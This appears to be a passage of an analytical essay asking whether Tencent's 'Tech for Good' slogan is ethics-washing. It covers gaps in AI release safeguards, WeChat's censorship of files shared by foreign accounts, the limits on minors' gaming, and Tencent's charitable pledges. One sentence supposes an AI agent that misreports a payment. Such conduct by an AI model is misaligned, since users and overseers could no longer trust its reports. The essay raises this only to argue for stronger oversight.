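| Tests of whether agents report their actions truthfully | Red-teaming (staff attack a system to find its weaknesses) and large-scale safety assessments, without results |
| A threshold for release | "Safety red lines" and a joint review before launch, without numbers |
| Someone who can refuse a release | An AI Technical Committee that provides assessments, without a stated veto |
| Limits on what the agent can do | Security for agents' data access and tool use, without stated payment limits |
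| A way to stop it quickly | Monitoring and "prompt response", without a deadline or a named shutdown power |

Tencent may well have some of the missing items internally, and a payment company certainly has spending limits and fraud controls. In the same April report, Tencent sets firm deadlines for its security teams, which must contain an intrusion within 30 minutes and deal with a critical vulnerability within two hours. Users would learn more from a similar deadline for suspending a misbehaving agent than from another principle. The 2019 World Economic Forum essay rightly said that AI development should not be "a secret undertaking by commercial companies".

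### "For good" as official language

Chinese leaders now talk about AI in much the same words. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Ma had asked his four questions eight years earlier. CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and develops "for good". The state broadcaster also said that measures "to forestall loss of control" need to be continually refined.

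The overlap shows that Tencent's slogan is politically safe, and probably that the company likes to be seen on the government's side. It doesn't show that either copied the other. Tencent was using 科技向善 by 2018, three years before the Xi speech that Si quotes, but "for good" is a common enough idea that the government could have come to it independently. The overlap also isn't evidence of how Tencent's models behave.

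The shared words can also mean different things. For a safety researcher, a controllable system is one that people can correct or switch off. A government may also want control over what the system says, and the institute's list puts "political security" under reliability. A model could consistently avoid forbidden topics and still misreport a payment.

State television can discuss loss of control over AI, so the subject is unlikely to be too sensitive for a company report, which weakens one possible excuse for Tencent's silence.

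## Is Tech for Good ethics-washing?

Ethics-washing means using statements of ethical principle to improve a reputation or avert regulation without accepting real limits on conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes the result as "a communications layer" of values pages and principles, while product plans, release schedules and partnerships determine what a company does. In *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, Yang and Du of Tongji University in Shanghai define the term more strictly, requiring both a hypocritical motive and a false outcome.

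Tech for Good is partly ethics-washing, judging by whether Tencent has given anything up for the principle, whether outsiders can check that the company keeps to it, and whether anyone can enforce it. These questions are easier to answer than questions about motive, which outsiders can rarely prove and which Tencent's founders, lawyers and game designers probably don't share. Tencent does best on children's gaming, where the state can punish it for failing, and worst on WeChat, where the state's demands conflict with users' privacy. The accusation of ethics-washing is against the company, and no source found makes it against Cheng Wu.

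### Is the slogan too vague to break?

Nobody opposes using technology "for a good rather than bad purpose", as the Tencent Research Institute puts it, and the phrase doesn't specify what would violate it. Tencent could release almost any product and find some users who benefit. Yang and Du list the information gap between companies and everyone else as one cause of ethics-washing, but even a critic with all the facts couldn't show that Tencent had broken this promise.

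The reply is that mission statements are usually vague, and what matters is whether the company also has specific rules. Tencent has some, such as the rule in its 2019 mission statement that any game outside its system against excessive play would close. A reporter could catch Tencent breaking that rule by finding a game that was still running outside the system.

Tencent's arrangements for checking this work are weaker. According to its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026), a board committee oversees the work and meets the responsible working group twice a year. The working group has special committees for privacy, biodiversity, diversity, supply chains, and "culture and communication", the last of which is supposed to strengthen recognition from outsiders. No committee is dedicated to children's gaming or AI, though other teams at Tencent handle both.

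An outside firm gave the report "limited assurance", a lighter check than a full audit. The check covers what the company reports, not whether its products are good for people. Academic attention isn't always independent either. In November 2025 the National University of Singapore's business school hosted a conference called "Technology for Good". Tencent and the Centre for Governance and Sustainability co-published the papers as *Proceedings of Tencent* (2025), though the research may still be sound.

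### Surveillance on WeChat

The best evidence that Tencent's conduct contradicts its principle comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. WeChat blocks politically sensitive files for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, partly by using hashes, which are short codes computed from files to identify them. When someone sends a file to one of these accounts, WeChat compares the file's hash with an index of banned hashes and immediately blocks any match. In late 2019, a new sensitive document would get through until a slower analysis of its contents added its hash to the index.

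Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) used this delay to test whether WeChat also analysed files that foreign accounts sent to each other. The researchers took a document containing the name of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and added random characters to give it a hash WeChat had never seen. They sent it in a group chat of three accounts with Canadian phone numbers, and then in a second group that included a Chinese account. WeChat immediately blocked it for the Chinese account.

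The same thing happened on all three days they tried it, with a new document each time. They had also sent at least 100 new documents straight to a Chinese account, and all of those got through at first. So WeChat must have examined the three documents while only the Canadian-registered accounts had them. Three documents is a small sample, but the contrast is hard to explain any other way.

The researchers needed a different comparison for images, because WeChat sometimes blocked new ones immediately. They used copies of a cartoon of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. WeChat blocked all 60 copies that had first passed through the foreign chat, and 49 of the 60 that had not. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

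Citizen Lab found no censorship within the foreign chats themselves. The harm is that people outside China were unknowingly helping to censor people inside it. Neither Tencent's privacy documents nor its response to the researchers' formal request for their data clearly explained the practice. Citizen Lab ran the first of these tests on 27 November 2019, sixteen days after Tencent made Tech for Good part of its mission.

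Lau had defended Tencent's privacy record earlier that year. WARC, a marketing news service, quotes him as saying that "we actually care more about user privacy" because the company started as a social network. He called the European Union's data protection law "a huge inspiration" and said Tencent must hold its integrity "above the requirements of the law". Tencent chose this standard for itself, though Lau was speaking before the study and so wasn't responding to it.

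Chinese law explains much of the censorship of Chinese accounts, because a platform that fails to police content, including anything "disrupting social order", risks a fine or the loss of its licence. The law is a weaker excuse for analysing foreigners' files without telling them. Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020) reports that Tencent responded to the study the next day with an assurance about content shared among international users, but this does not explain how a file sent only by foreign accounts came to be on the block list.

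The tests are seven years old, and Tencent has since set up a group-level committee on personal information. WeChat may well have changed, but an outsider would have to repeat the tests to find out.

### Limits on children's gaming

Critics of Tencent's games have a simpler complaint, that the company profits from products children find hard to put down. Tencent can reply that it has restricted children's play since 2017, and this reply includes figures, unlike the privacy defence.

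The state imposed its strictest limits in September 2021, allowing minors to play online games only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and holidays. In its results for that quarter, Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China that month, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But a child who plays on an adult's account counts as an adult in this figure. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts to get round the limits. The true fall was therefore probably smaller than Tencent reported.

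Surveys also suggest that playing time fell. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,715 young people with an average age of about 11. It reported that daily play had dropped from 60 minutes to 44 and that 93.6% complied with the rule. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed 459 rural adolescents for a year. Among those with signs of smartphone addiction, weekly play fell from 3.5 hours to 2.6. Both studies rely on children's own accounts, and some children may have under-reported their play because the state had just restricted it.

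Wang's study is better designed, because it compares high-school students under 18 with those just over 18, before and after the 2021 rule. Minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older students'. However, Wang found no measurable improvement in the minors' grades, effort at school or health, and their reported well-being fell slightly.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*. They analysed seven billion hours of play from the weeks around 1 November 2019, when an earlier state limit of 90 minutes on ordinary days took effect. They classed an account as heavy if it was used for more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of heavy accounts rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88%, and a later check around the 2021 rule also showed no fall.

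This is weak evidence about Tencent. The data came from Unity, whose software developers use to build games, and mostly covered small companies. It also didn't include players' ages. If minors made up only about 6% of play, as on Tencent's games in 2020, they could have cut back sharply without much effect on the total. Zendle and colleagues recognise this problem but still think an ineffective policy is the most likely explanation. They also suggest that children may have moved from large companies that obeyed the rule to small ones that didn't, in which case Tencent's own figures would show a larger fall than there was in children's play overall.

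The limits did cost Tencent money. GamesIndustry.biz quotes the company as saying that minors' share of its domestic game receipts fell from 4.8% to 1.1% over the same year. If adults' spending stayed the same, Tencent lost a little under 4% of those receipts. Few companies would give up that much just to support a slogan, but the loss is manageable, and after September 2021 the law required the limits.

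### Voluntary measures and legal duties

Tencent was under heavy public pressure when it put limits on *Honor of Kings* in 2017, so the limits were voluntary only in the sense that the law didn't require them. China already required anti-addiction software in online games, but according to Wang there was no specific cap on minors' playing time until late 2019.

The timing of Tencent's promise to close games outside the system makes it less impressive. Tencent published it on 11 November 2019, ten days after the state's 90-minute limit came into force. The company had been extending the system to all its games that year, so it may have decided on the policy earlier. But by the time of the announcement, a game without time limits for minors was already illegal.

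In its five-year review of July 2026, Tencent itself describes the system as strictly carrying out national rules. It says it introduced both face recognition and AI that looks for children using adults' accounts on its own initiative, to deal with evasion. These measures and the parental platform, which Tencent says has served more than 80 million families, are the best candidates for voluntary measures today.

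The state also has aims beyond children's health. Fortune (2021) reports that the government put game approvals under the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and that the 2019 rules also restricted content. The same government that limits children's gaming requires WeChat to censor, so it is a strong enforcer of Tech for Good when its own aims overlap with the principle and a poor one otherwise.

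### Does the language serve to please the state?

In July 2021, during a crackdown on China's technology companies, Pony Ma spoke by audio link to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*, published in the South China Morning Post, Feng reports that Ma talked about using AI to search for new stars, repeated the slogan and avoided mentioning the crackdown. The market regulator had recently announced 22 fines of 500,000 yuan each over irregular mergers. Five were on Tencent, totaling 2.5 million yuan, a trivial sum for the company. The larger worry was a report that Beijing might block its planned merger of two streaming businesses, Huya and Douyu.

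Tencent's pledges are better evidence than Ma's silence, which proves little because hardly any Chinese chief executive would have criticised the regulators from that stage. TechCentral's *Tencent founder dangles billions in aid as antitrust scrutiny grows* (2021) noted that the company's April pledge of 50 billion yuan closely followed Xi Jinping's priorities. In August Tencent pledged another 50 billion for rural development, low earners and education, according to China Daily (2021). This second programme took its name from "common prosperity", Xi's phrase for reducing inequality.

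By April 2022, Tencent was saying that new regulations had come in "to correct misbehaviour by industry participants". Li and Zhang call the company an "institutional chameleon" for adapting in this way. In *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*, Schneider traces Ma's interest in social responsibility to an earlier shock, when the government froze approvals for games to charge money.

Lau said the opposite in 2019, that human good comes from within and not from government enforcement. The first gaming limits offer some support for his view, since they predate both the freeze and the crackdown, but the 2021 pledges don't support it.

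By May 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that Beijing had become friendlier to technology companies, though the limits on minors still stood. If Tencent had been paying only for protection, it could have started to cut back. Tencent (2026) put the cost of its social value and common prosperity programmes at 2.57 billion yuan in 2025, the same as in 2024, which counts against that most cynical reading. But revenue grew by 14% to 751.8 billion yuan, so the programmes' share of it fell from 0.39% to 0.34%, and one year is a short test.

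Yang and Du's definition of ethics-washing requires the benefits to be false, and wanting to please the government also doesn't make them false. By Tencent's count, its projects had provided a million screenings of newborns for heart defects and hearing loss by the end of 2025, and had screened 700,000 women for cancer.

### The 50 billion yuan pledge

Tencent reports spending 15.7 billion yuan on Sustainable Social Value projects over five years, which is 31% of what it pledged in April 2021, or 16% of its two pledges combined.

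The figures don't prove that Tencent broke a promise, though it looks that way. Neither the English release (Tencent, 2021) nor the Chinese version gave a deadline. The English text calls the 50 billion "initial capital" and the Chinese text calls it a first phase (首期). In August, Tencent described its second pledge only as "long-term and constant".

The totals may also measure different things. Money that Tencent has set aside or promised to scientists for future years could count towards the pledge but not yet as spending. The five-year review has no annual breakdown and leaves unclear whether the 15.7 billion includes the common prosperity programme. The 2.57 billion in the yearly accounts covers both programmes and consists mainly of donations and expenses, so it can't replace the missing breakdown.

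The pace was still slow for such a large announcement. At an average of 3.1 billion yuan a year, Tencent would need about 16 years, or until around 2037, to spend the first 50 billion. If the total covers both programmes, spending the full 100 billion would take until the 2050s.

The spending also differs from a limit on a product. Tencent says it paid for its social value work from investment gains and kept it separate from its product development budget. It also leaves the cost out of its preferred measure of core profit. A game or advertising team therefore gives up nothing when the company funds a cancer screening, so the money, however useful, doesn't show that Tencent accepts limits on its business. Tencent could at least settle the doubts about the pledge by publishing what it has committed and paid under each programme each year.
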